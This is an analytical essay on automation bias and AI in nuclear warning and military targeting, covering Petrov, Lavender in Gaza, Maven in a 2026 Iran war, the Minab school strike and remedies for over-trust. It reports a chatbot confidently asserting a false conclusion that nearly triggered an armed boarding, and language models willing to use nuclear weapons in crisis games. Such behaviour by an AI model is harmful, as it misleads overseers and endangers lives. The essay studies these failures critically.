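Petrov had good reasons to doubt the warning. He had worked on the warning system's software (Russia Matters, *Nuclear Near Miss*, 2018) and knew its faults, and the system had gone into service the year before, when it was not fully ready. Physics Today notes that ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual. He had also learned in training to expect hundreds of missiles.

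The small number of missiles was itself strong evidence of a false alarm. Suppose that one real attack in 100 would start with about five missiles, and that half of all false alarms show about that many. Seeing about five missiles would then lower an alarm's chance of being real from 9% to 0.2%. This reasoning worked for Petrov but would have failed in November 1979, when the screens showed a full-scale attack. It can also fail if an enemy opens with a few missiles aimed at leaders and command posts.

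The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) probably overstates the danger when he writes, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. Several higher command centres would have examined the alarm, and Soviet plans called for launching missiles only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. But Petrov could not know how his superiors would react in a tense year. The United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe, as *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) points out.

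### RYAN and the dispute over 1983

The Soviet Union also tried to predict an attack before any launch. Its RYAN programme, named after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack, grew out of a secret meeting in May 1981. At that meeting, KGB head Yuri Andropov accused the Reagan administration of preparing for war, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018). Soviet intelligence officers abroad were to look for signs of preparation, such as lights on late in government offices.

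A programme that watches for signs of an attack can produce alarming evidence in peacetime. Suppose officers watch for 100 signs, each of which has a 5% chance of appearing in any month for innocent reasons. They will report an average of five signs a month even if nobody is planning an attack. To interpret those reports, analysts need to know how often each sign appears in normal times, and they need officers to report when a sign is absent as well as when it appears.

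In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters practised running a fictional war that began in Yemen. According to the museum's account, the exercise almost prompted nuclear war. *Operation RYAN, Able Archer 83, and Miscalculation* (Jones, 2008) likewise describes a "dangerous and secret nuclear confrontation" that year.

The historian Simon Miles rejects this view in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). He finds that RYAN was nowhere near operational during Able Archer, and that the Soviet Union and its allies watched the exercise calmly. He calls the whole war scare mythical in a later article, *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021).

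Miles has the stronger case that a pre-emptive attack was not close. High tension and frightening rhetoric show that Soviet leaders had reasons to be afraid, but not that they seriously considered attacking. His evidence cannot rule out that a few leaders were privately afraid, since officers who watch an exercise calmly may not know what their leaders think. But if RYAN was barely working, it is a poor example of a trusted forecast nearly causing a war, and better evidence that a frightened government will try to build a forecasting system around the threat it already expects.

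### Does AI make a first strike more likely?

Horowitz argues that the effect of AI on nuclear risk depends mainly on how confident states are in their second-strike capability, meaning their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state that expects its submarines to survive has little reason to risk using unreliable automation, but one that fears losing its nuclear forces in the first few minutes may accept a higher risk of error for greater speed. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted to do so than the United States.

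This fits the *S*/*L* rule, because forces that can survive an attack reduce *L* and so raise the threshold for striking first. They may also lower *p*, since an enemy that expects retaliation is less likely to attack. But Horowitz says there isn't yet enough evidence to test how AI affects nuclear stability, so his argument is still an untested prediction.

AI could also weaken the confidence his argument depends on. Drones, sensors and software may help one state track another's missile launchers and submarines. Horowitz doubts that this will work well, since a mobile launcher can move before a weapon reaches it and the ocean is hard to monitor. But a state that believes its launchers are visible has more reason to fear a first strike, even if it is wrong.

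An attacker who over-trusts such tracking is also dangerous, because a leader may mistake a high chance of destroying each launcher for a high chance of destroying them all. Suppose an enemy has 100 launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is only about 37%. At 95% per launcher, it is 0.6%, and an average of five would survive to retaliate.

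States may also automate for reasons other than weakness. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, asked more than 100 British members of Parliament and over 1,000 members of the public about a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervened. When an automated system would carry out the threat, the politicians were nine percentage points more willing to back down, although they did not find the threat more believable on average. A state with secure nuclear forces might therefore automate to frighten others, which weakens the case that confidence in a second strike is enough to keep it cautious.

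### Minutes lost and minutes gained

The opposing worry is that AI will leave leaders too little time to think, whatever forces their state has. Horowitz writes that faster conventional warfare could make leaders fear losing before they can make a reasoned decision, and push them towards launching on warning or delegating authority in advance. People in a hurry also rely more on intuition.

Speed can also make a pre-emptive attack less likely, because detecting and assessing a threat faster leaves more time to check the warning before impact. Suppose a missile will land in ten minutes, assessing the warning takes four minutes, and the leader needs three to decide. That leaves three minutes for another check. If software cuts the assessment to one minute, the time for another check rises to six minutes.

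The minutes that faster software saves are valuable mainly because independent evidence often arrives late. In October 1979, no second radar had confirmed the track as the predicted time of impact approached. In 1983, several minutes had to pass before the lack of detections by ground radars could count as evidence against the alarm. A government is safer if it uses faster software to check again than if it uses it to respond sooner, because responding sooner gives up the kind of evidence that ended those alarms.

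Horowitz expects trust in a new technology to pass through three periods. Automation bias is most dangerous in the first, when people overestimate how well the technology works. After some failures, they trust it less than they should. Eventually, they learn from experience how well it works. He presents this as a simplified model, and it may describe nuclear warning poorly because the third period requires feedback. No one has a record of real nuclear attacks on which to train or test a detector, so developers have to use simulated ones.

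Experience with false alarms can show how often a system produces them, but only until developers replace that system. Detecting a launch is also a much narrower task than advising on a response. Some language models have been willing to use nuclear weapons in crisis games, which is a good reason to keep the two tasks separate.

### Could better forecasts prevent a war?

Better forecasts could prevent a war by showing frightened leaders that no attack is coming. Suppose a government will strike first if it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 60%, and it currently puts that chance at 70%. The government has a system that finds signs of preparation in 90% of cases where the enemy is preparing to attack, and wrongly finds them in 10% of cases where it isn't. If the system finds nothing, the probability of an attack falls to about 21%, and the government should wait.

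Algorithm aversion could then cause the war, because a leader who dismisses the reassuring result out of distrust for machines will still see a 70% chance of being attacked and will strike first. The reassurance could also calm both sides, because Schelling's multiplier works in reverse. When one government is less afraid, the other has less reason to expect an attack from it.

But an enemy planning to attack will try to look peaceful. If it can hide its preparations half the time, the same all-clear lowers the probability of attack only from 70% to 56%, barely below the threshold. A government that takes the all-clear to mean the probability is zero may leave its forces exposed. Israel's commanders also had reassuring forecasts before the attacks of 1973 and 2023.

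An enemy who does not want war can help by making its peaceful intentions easier to check. In a 1960 essay, reprinted in 2005, Schelling (2005) urged states to explore military cooperation with potential enemies to make war less likely. The United States and the Soviet Union did something like this in September 1976, when they updated their agreement on the Washington-Moscow hotline by signing a protocol on emergency "NUCFLASH" messages. The protocol may have stayed entirely secret until 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

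A reassuring message from the enemy is weak evidence on its own, because an enemy planning to attack would send one too. It is stronger evidence if it contains something the recipient can verify, such as the time and place of a missile test that has just appeared on its radar.

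## What do the wars in Gaza and Iran show?

In both wars, people approved targets that AI systems had helped find, apparently with too little checking. Automation bias is only part of the explanation, because commanders also accepted more civilian deaths, worked from old data and put speed first. In the clearest reported case of automation bias, a false intelligence report nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. There is no known public record of an AI forecast shaping the decision to attack Iran.

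### Lavender and Gospel

Israel used two AI systems to propose targets in Gaza after the attack of 7 October 2023. Gospel recommended buildings, and Lavender marked individuals as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of Israel's military, said analysts used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the software could produce 100 a day.

Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, which interviewed six intelligence officers anonymously. They said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. Officers had checked a random sample of several hundred names and found about 90% correct, and the army then approved wide use of the lists. According to Keating's (2026) summary of the investigation in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, personnel often acted as a "rubber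 stamp" for the system despite its errors. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

If the 10% error rate applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Israel did not strike everyone on the list, so this is not a count of deaths. The true error rate could be higher or lower, because officers could only check Lavender's output against the intelligence they had.

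Confirming that a target is a man catches very few mistakes. Suppose that 10 of 100 people are marked as targets by mistake, and one of those 10 is a woman. The check removes her and leaves nine errors among 99 people, so the error rate falls only from 10% to 9.1%.

A longer check would have been feasible. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,170 hours, which 30 officers working 50 hours a week could finish in about four weeks. Ten minutes might still be too short to establish whether a man was a fighter, but it would allow an officer to look at more than the man's sex.

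The Israeli military disputes this account, saying that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that analysts must examine each target independently under international law and the military's own rules.

Both sides could be right about the rules, because an army can require an independent examination and its officers can still spend only 20 seconds on it. They disagree more directly about what Lavender does, and outsiders can't settle that without access to the software or the records of its use. Six officers described the same practice, which is meaningful evidence, but they may not represent every unit.

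Their account also seems to conflict with *Black Box Warfare*, whose experiment found that Israeli personnel judging a case trusted an AI less than they trusted human intelligence officers. But officers in the war had permission to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying data, according to +972's sources. Even a sceptical officer may approve a target quickly when superiors have made quick approval the normal procedure.

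If the army measured a 10% error rate and accepted it, its leaders deliberately risked other people's lives, which is different from automation bias. They would have shown automation bias if they had trusted the 90% accuracy figure more than a sample of a few hundred names could justify, for example by assuming it would still hold after they changed whom the system was meant to identify.

### The limits that commanders set

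Commanders could change Lavender's error rate without changing the software. +972's sources said Lavender marked more people, including police officers and civil defence workers, when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly.

Suppose 30,000 fighters live among 500,000 men. With a strict cut-off, a system lists 60% of the fighters and 0.3% of the other men. That gives 18,000 fighters and 1,410 others, so about 7% of the names are wrong. With a looser cut-off, it lists 90% of the fighters and 3% of the others. That gives 27,000 fighters and 14,100 others, so about 34% of the names are wrong. An officer who learned to trust the strict list would have good reason to distrust the loose one, although both come from the same program.

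Commanders also decided how many bystanders a strike could kill. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, even when the target was a low-ranking fighter. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had approved most strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt, and the limit had rarely reached ten. The Israeli military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed but said its forces had followed the law.

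This limit could matter far more than the software's mistakes. In 100 strikes on individuals, a 10% error rate means ten of the targets are the wrong people. A limit of 20 civilians per strike allows up to 2,000 bystanders to die, even if every target is a fighter. Most strikes would kill fewer than the limit, but a perfectly accurate Lavender would still have left most of the risk to bystanders in place.

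AI makes a permissive limit on civilian deaths more dangerous by supplying more targets. An army that finds 50 targets a year and accepts 20 civilian deaths for each could kill up to 1,000 civilians a year within its limit. With 100 new targets a day, the same limit would allow 1,000 deaths in half a day. The reporting on Gaza supports blaming commanders' thresholds for much of the harm, but the software allowed them to apply those thresholds to many more targets.

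### More than 13,000 targets in 38 days

The US campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began alongside Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. That is about one target every 86 seconds on the first day and about 340 a day over the whole period.

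The Maven Smart System was central to this tempo. The Pentagon added Anthropic's Claude to Maven in late 2024, and Claude helped users list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. After a strike, the system could review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The Pentagon did not say exactly how it used Claude in the opening attack, according to the CBS News report *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*. CNN's sources said such tools flagged potential targets for commanders (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*).

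Faster warnings also protected American crews. The Washington Institute reports that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time needed to send threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A commander who rejected those warnings out of distrust for software would endanger crews.

Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns that operators have very little time to review an AI system's output and that mistakes will follow (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September were similarly concerned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

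Many people can review targets in parallel, and they can prepare fixed targets months in advance, so the 86 seconds between strikes does not show how long anyone had to review a target. Time pressure is therefore a better excuse for a mistake about a mobile missile launcher than for one about a building.

A single error among the first 1,000 targets would not show that Maven was unusually inaccurate. With an error rate of one in 1,000, the chance of at least one error on the first day would be about 63%, and 13,000 targets would include about 13 errors. Nobody has published a count of wrong targets, so the real rate can't be calculated. The White House said that every target was legitimate, but journalists documented damage to civilian facilities, according to Klare.

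### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. Sources give different death tolls, and the latest, from O'Connor on 26 November, is 156 civilians, including 120 children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so accounts of the causes rely heavily on anonymous officials.

The Pentagon's data on the site were years out of date. The school building once belonged to a Revolutionary Guards naval base, but a fence built between 2013 and 2016 separated it from the base, according to The New York Times (2026). Satellite images show that the school had separate entrances by early 2016, and an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The error came from outdated target coding at the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Just Security's account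 of the preliminary inquiry.

One analyst had noticed the change and written a note in 2019 identifying the building as a school, but the people preparing the strike never saw it because their systems did not connect, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises.

People then missed or passed up chances to correct the error. The Pentagon's software for developing targets included alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", which directly contributed to the strike, they said (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026).

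The sources in Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) also blame people, but say that reviewers who had only the old data saw no reason for doubt. This is hard to reconcile with CNN's account, in which people bypassed warnings that the data were old. Perhaps those people were not the ones who later reviewed the target.

Staff may have ignored the alerts because most of them didn't reveal a problem, which can make checking seem like a waste of time. But the time needed is very small compared with the deaths at Minab. If 600 of 1,000 planned targets carried a warning about old data and each took ten minutes to check, 20 analysts could check them all in five hours.

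A shortage of trained people may have made checking harder. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he said targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

Accounts of AI's part in the strike have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. In May, Klare wrote that AI's role was unclear, but he also described a preliminary assessment that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. In September, Bloomberg reported that an internal Pentagon review blamed old intelligence, late updates to satellite images and excessive trust in AI (Vedomosti's *Bloomberg*, 2026).

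The September account deserves more weight than the early denials because Bloomberg's sources included officials involved in the review. It still does not make AI the main cause. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) also lists staffing cuts and outdated data, although its headline suggests that AI was the main cause.

Maven could have contributed even if it only passed on a wrong label. Users would have shown automation bias if they assumed that it had already compared the label with recent images and therefore saw less reason to look at those images themselves. But if CNN's sources are right, officials also rejected the software's warnings, which is the opposite of deferring to a machine. Haste can explain both, since accepting the target and dismissing the alert was the fastest way to proceed.

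The reported fault was an old entry in a database, and a human analyst who relied on that entry would have made the same mistake. Poor object recognition therefore does not explain the error well. Military Times cites older data in which Maven was about 60% accurate and human analysts 84%. Those figures would be relevant if Maven had misclassified an image of a school as a barracks.

Armed forces have made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Planners had picked the wrong building, and the databases that should have exposed the error still listed the embassy at its old address.

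### What changed in Maven

US Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. Central Command also now draws on more open sources and has tightened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

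These changes address the reported causes, but Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so an old label can remain there for the next user. The new flags also help only if people act on them, and at Minab people reportedly bypassed existing alerts.

Better flags could make staff less careful about targets that have none. Suppose that five of 1,000 planned targets have become civilian. Human checks that catch 60% of such errors would leave two, and flags that catch 80% would leave one. Using both would leave an average of 0.4, if the two methods miss errors independently. Staff who rely on the flags alone would therefore leave two and a half times as many errors as staff who also keep checking. Central Command has published no results that show whether staff still check unflagged targets.

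Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer after a strike. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost at once that the Minab site had been hit. More than 120 days later, the military had published no findings. It evidently learned enough to change Maven, but outsiders cannot judge whether it learned the right lessons.

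### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an AI error almost led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East, CNN reported on 18 September (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises what four people familiar with the incident told CNN.

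1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military.
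4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft took off, and armed personnel got ready to board.
5. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation.

The analyst seems to have made an error of commission by passing on a wrong answer without adequately checking it. If the officers who received the report did not know that a chatbot had identified the cargo, they were trusting a colleague and a familiar format rather than a machine. Automation bias in one person can therefore mislead many others who never used the machine.

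Using AI a second time made the claim look stronger without adding any evidence. The report's standard form apparently made it look like a conventional intelligence product. Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming expert at Stanford and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out the uncertainty in their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

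The officers should also have been suspicious because the base rate was low. Very few ships carry such components, so even a fairly accurate system's report of them would probably be false, as with missile alarms in peacetime.

Even a small chance might be too high to ignore when nuclear weapons are involved, but the officers could still have reread the intelligence before sending anyone to board. A cargo ship is slow enough that they probably had hours to do so. Rereading it would have taken little effort compared with the harm from a clash with a nuclear power, which a boarding could have led to. Somebody did check the intelligence, but only after aircraft were in the air.

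One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war", which may be too strong. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. China agreed to an inspection in Saudi Arabia, which found none, and the dispute ended without fighting. But an armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous than that inspection. CNN could not determine what the ship in 2026 was carrying.

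The chatbot's answer concerned an existing fact, so people could check it before acting. A forecast of what China or Iran would do next might have gone through the same two steps and reached commanders in the same format, but there would have been no manifest to check it against. CNN also found that US military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

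### Did speed make leaders too sure of victory?

Feldstein makes the best-known argument that AI contributed to strategic overconfidence in the Iran war. He told O'Connor that leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were surprised when speed and scale did not bring victory. He says AI targeting systems are meant to find as many valuable targets as possible and do not address whether striking them will achieve a political goal.

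The war's course fits his argument. In July, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets, according to Axios sources that O'Connor cites. In late November, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, and few oil tankers were risking the Strait of Hormuz. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla (2026) also argues that AI-aided air power failed against Iran.

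Cooper, who measures success differently, said the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. A campaign can destroy missiles and radars quickly without making a government give in, so part of the dispute is about what the war was for.

Suppose leaders think destroying 13,000 targets gives them an 80% chance of forcing Iran to accept their terms, when the true chance is 30%. Software that helps them destroy the targets in 38 days instead of 100 will not correct that mistake, only let them discover it sooner. A large, precise count of destroyed targets can distract commanders from whether the plan is working, as the truck counts on the Ho Chi Minh Trail did.

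Speed can still improve the chance of success somewhat. In Klare's account, US officials indicated that rapid retargeting kept Iran from rebuilding its forces, and a slower campaign might have let it recover between strikes. Feldstein's argument is strongest against leaders who assumed that this military advantage would produce a political settlement.

It is harder to show that leaders made this assumption because of AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced his "AI-first" strategy less than two months before the war, so enthusiasm for the technology preceded it. Cooper said AI helped leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react", but he said this in March, after the war had begun. Feldstein's interpretation is informed, but he cites no document or meeting showing that faster targeting made anyone expect a shorter war.

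### The human forecasts

There is better evidence that leaders disregarded accurate forecasts from people. Ewers and Tabatabai write in *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy* that US planners had tested scenarios like this war for decades. Those scenarios always included the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, yet the administration seemed surprised when it happened. Analysts had also expected Iran's government to survive the killing of its senior leaders, which it did.

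Ewers and Tabatabai ask whether the president and his closest advisers took these findings seriously. They suggest that the administration may have expected a repeat of the Twelve-Day War of June 2025, or of Iran's muted response when the United States killed General Qasem Soleimani in 2020. Two recent successes could explain overconfidence without any role for software.

The experts were wrong about some things. They expected Iran's allies, such as Hezbollah and the Houthis, to do more. They also thought Iran would spare Gulf states it did not consider involved in the conflict, but it attacked all six Gulf countries on the first day. Many expected it to close the strait only as a last resort, and few foresaw that it would let selected ships through and charge some of them tolls. A president who followed the experts completely would still have been surprised, though probably not by the survival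 of Iran's government or the danger to shipping.

Ewers and Tabatabai are among the analysts whose record they judge, so they may be somewhat generous to it. They also infer what leaders believed from what they did and failed to prepare for. But a leader who believes a forecast may still accept the risk, so failing to prepare does not prove disbelief.

An article in Small Wars Journal by Konstantinos Nizamis, a retired Greek air force intelligence analyst, explains the failed predictions without mentioning AI. He argues that the surprise attack on Israel in 1973 led it to favour acting early against any major threat. Israeli planners came to treat Iran as a threat to their country's existence and gave little weight to evidence that did not fit. He also blames wishful thinking about Iran's weakness. Some saw the large protests in January 2026 as the start of the government's collapse, although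 its willingness to kill protesters was a sign that it could hold on.

Nizamis calls his findings provisional because most of the documents are still secret. He also says that every prediction failed, which is too sweeping if planners foresaw the closure of the strait. But like Ewers and Tabatabai, he says that people had useful evidence before the war and that their assumptions kept them from using it.

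Feldstein could be right as well. A leader impressed by the new targeting systems might have dismissed the old forecasts because they were based on a slower war. AI would then have increased overconfidence without producing any forecast. This is plausible, but there is much less public evidence for it than there is that leaders had human warnings and acted as though those warnings were wrong.

### The decision to attack

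Public accounts of AI in the Iran war describe it finding and ranking targets, matching weapons to them, planning strikes and assessing damage. Maven also generated what the Pentagon's AI chief called courses of action, but his examples were attack routes and choices of munitions, not advice to a president on whether Iran's government would fall.

No public record shows that officials consulted an AI forecast, but they could have done so in secret. If anyone had asked ordinary language models, the answers might have been reassuring. On the day before the strikes, all five models that Li and colleagues tested predicted a fairly quick resolution. That is a reason to worry about using such models to forecast wars, but it is not evidence that anyone in Washington or Jerusalem used them.

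The main forecasts behind the war were also much older than the technology. Benjamin Netanyahu told Israel's parliament in 1992 that Iran would be able to build a nuclear weapon within three to five years, and he repeated similar warnings for decades, as Nizamis recounts. The missed dates do not prove that the threat was imaginary, because Iran might have come closer to a weapon without other countries' sanctions, sabotage and air strikes against its programme.

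The attack based on those warnings was preventive, not pre-emptive. The United States and Israel struck during negotiations, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had found no evidence of an active weapons programme, according to Nizamis. Leaders therefore probably had more time to question their forecasts than a warning officer has when missiles appear on the screen.

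## What reduces over-trust, and at what cost?

In experiments with mostly civilian participants, researchers have found several ways to reduce over-trust, such as letting people practise with a system that fails, having them decide before they see its advice, and giving them evidence they can check quickly. These measures take time, and some can make people reject good advice as well as bad. International texts on military AI mention automation bias, but the most detailed one covers autonomous weapons, not planning software.

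### Practising with a system that fails

Training that includes failures lets people discover a system's errors before those errors can hurt anyone. *Check the box!* reviews civilian experiments in which people practised controlling a process with an automated aid that sometimes failed. They relied on the aid less in the later test.

Explaining automation bias also helps. In Skitka's comparison of crews with people flying alone, participants who learned what automation bias was and were encouraged to verify the aid's advice did better than those who had no such instruction or were merely prompted to verify. In the hiring experiment in *Check the box!*, people warned about system errors also verified more.

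Introducing people to an AI system without showing them its failures may increase over-trust. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly, so experience protected them only partly. The study had no group that saw early failures, so it can't show how much the flawless start contributed. But an army that introduces a planning system with a polished demonstration gives its officers a similar start.

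Instructors probably have to plant the failures, because a trainee who sees 20 forecasts from a system that is wrong one time in 20 has a 36% chance of seeing no errors. Planting five errors among the 20 ensures that trainees see some, but it also suggests an error rate five times the real one, and trainees may then reject good advice. The process-control experiments showed that people relied on the aid less, but not whether they relied on it appropriately. Instructors should therefore tell trainees the real error rate and let them practise accepting correct forecasts too.

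Seeing automation fail does not fully restore people's vigilance. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites a study in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand. Training may have helped the West Point cadets resist wrong advice, but nobody has shown that it did.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing functions are measures that interrupt automatic acceptance of advice, such as requiring people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's. According to the research that *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews, these measures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions.

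Some methods for reducing over-trust in AI resemble ones doctors and pilots already used, such as checklists and pauses to consider another diagnosis. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites a study in which people who had to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong over-relied on it significantly less than people who only received explanations. But users often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome, and interrupting them too much can slow their work and make them trust the system too little.

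Forcing people to think does not always help. *AI Watchdog* reports that three measures designed to do this failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. The measures worked least well for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. They may also fail for military planners, because predicting what a patient will do is closer to predicting an enemy's move than most laboratory tasks are.

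Deciding first can also make people stubborn. In the aircraft-recognition experiments, which used this method, many people who started with a wrong answer probably kept it when the AI was right.

A full enemy estimate may take hours to write, but in five minutes an officer can write down a probability, the main reason for it and what evidence would change it. The staff can also use these records to compare officers' accuracy with the system's. If officers' first estimates are right 60% of the time and the system's forecasts 75%, the staff has good reason to defer to the system more often. Recording first estimates can therefore expose algorithm aversion as well as automation bias.

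### Showing uncertainty and sources

A commander can use a confidence figure to judge how much to trust a forecast only if the figure is well calibrated, so the display should also show how often similar forecasts have come true. An overall average can still mislead. For the ship-steering experiments in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, the researchers made automated advice wrong more often on harder problems because they considered this highly plausible for real systems. Suppose a planning system is right in 98% of easy cases and 68% of hard ones, and 90% of cases are easy. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but a commander who relies on that figure in a hard case will overestimate the forecast's reliability by 27 percentage points.

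Sources are also worth showing, because they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. For a forecast, a source might be the satellite image in which the system counted supply trucks. *Check the box!* also recommends showing users less heavily summarised data. This means more reading, which officers who are short of time may skip.

A system can also warn users when an output may be unreliable. Jovchevski and colleagues call such warnings "defeaters" and want them to make the operator look at other evidence before deciding. A planning system might warn that it has not used the patrol's report, or that the enemy has changed its routine since the system was trained. Warnings that appear too often can lose their effect, and at Minab people reportedly ignored alerts about old data.

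The form of the advice also affects over-trust. In a simulated engine fire described by Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of pilots shut down the wrong engine when an automated checklist told them to, compared with 25% who made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. A planning system could likewise show where the enemy is gathering without recommending that the southern force march. The staff would then have to work out the response themselves, which takes longer and loses the benefit of the system's good recommendations.

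### Why some explanations backfire

In five studies with 731 participants, summarised in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance only when using them to check the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. When checking is harder, people may take the existence of an explanation as a sign of competence and accept the answer. Jovchevski and colleagues cite work by Vered and others in which explanations sometimes increased automation bias.

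Suppose a forecast comes with the explanation that 40 fuel trucks have reached a northern depot, and a link to the image. An analyst can count the trucks in two minutes. If the explanation is instead that the enemy's doctrine favours the north, the analyst would have to study the doctrine and judge whether the enemy will follow it, which amounts to making the forecast again. The second explanation may be more persuasive, but it is much less useful for finding a mistake.

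Shortening an explanation does not necessarily make it safer. In another study that *AI Watchdog* cites, people relied on wrong answers less when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw the complete solution. A complete solution may give people more chances to notice a faulty step.

### Checking independently

In the hiring experiment, people who verified tended to choose better, but this does not prove that checking helps, because careful people may do both. It is still reasonable to expect a second look to help if the reviewer can reach a different answer.

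A reviewer asked to "confirm that this is a barracks" in a satellite image already knows the expected answer, so it is better to ask what the building is. Suppose five of 1,000 targets are wrong. A reviewer who sees the machine's label catches 40% of the errors, or two on average, while one who does not see it catches 70%, or 3.5 on average. But if the second reviewer also mislabels 3% of the correct targets, colleagues must recheck about 30 of them, which takes five hours at ten minutes each.

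Software can make some of these comparisons, as the changes to Maven after Minab are meant to do, but a second AI model with the same data may add little.

### Arguing against the forecast

A commander can also assign an officer or a separate team to argue that the forecast is wrong. The assignment protects them from seeming disloyal and gives the staff an alternative to consider. The British defence ministry's 2018 handbook *The Good Operation*, written after the Iraq War inquiry, encourages everyone to offer a "reasonable challenge" to a plan. The evidence for this remedy is weaker than the evidence for deciding first. The experiment in which people had to think of reasons the AI might be wrong is encouraging, but the participants were arguing with a machine rather than a colleague.

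When an officer has orders to object to every forecast, colleagues may learn to ignore the objections, because they cannot tell from an objection alone whether the forecast is wrong. The officer can help only through the quality of the argument. A sincere sceptic who volunteers an objection also provides evidence by choosing to speak up. For example, if the sceptic objects to half of wrong forecasts and a tenth of right ones, and 5% of forecasts are wrong, an objection raises the chance that a forecast is wrong from 5% to about 21%.

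Critics can also be wrong. In 1976, the US government invited outside experts, known as Team B, to challenge the CIA's assessment of Soviet military power. The CIA revised its estimates, but many historians now think Team B exaggerated the threat. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to challenge its own assessments, but Israel was surprised again in 2023.

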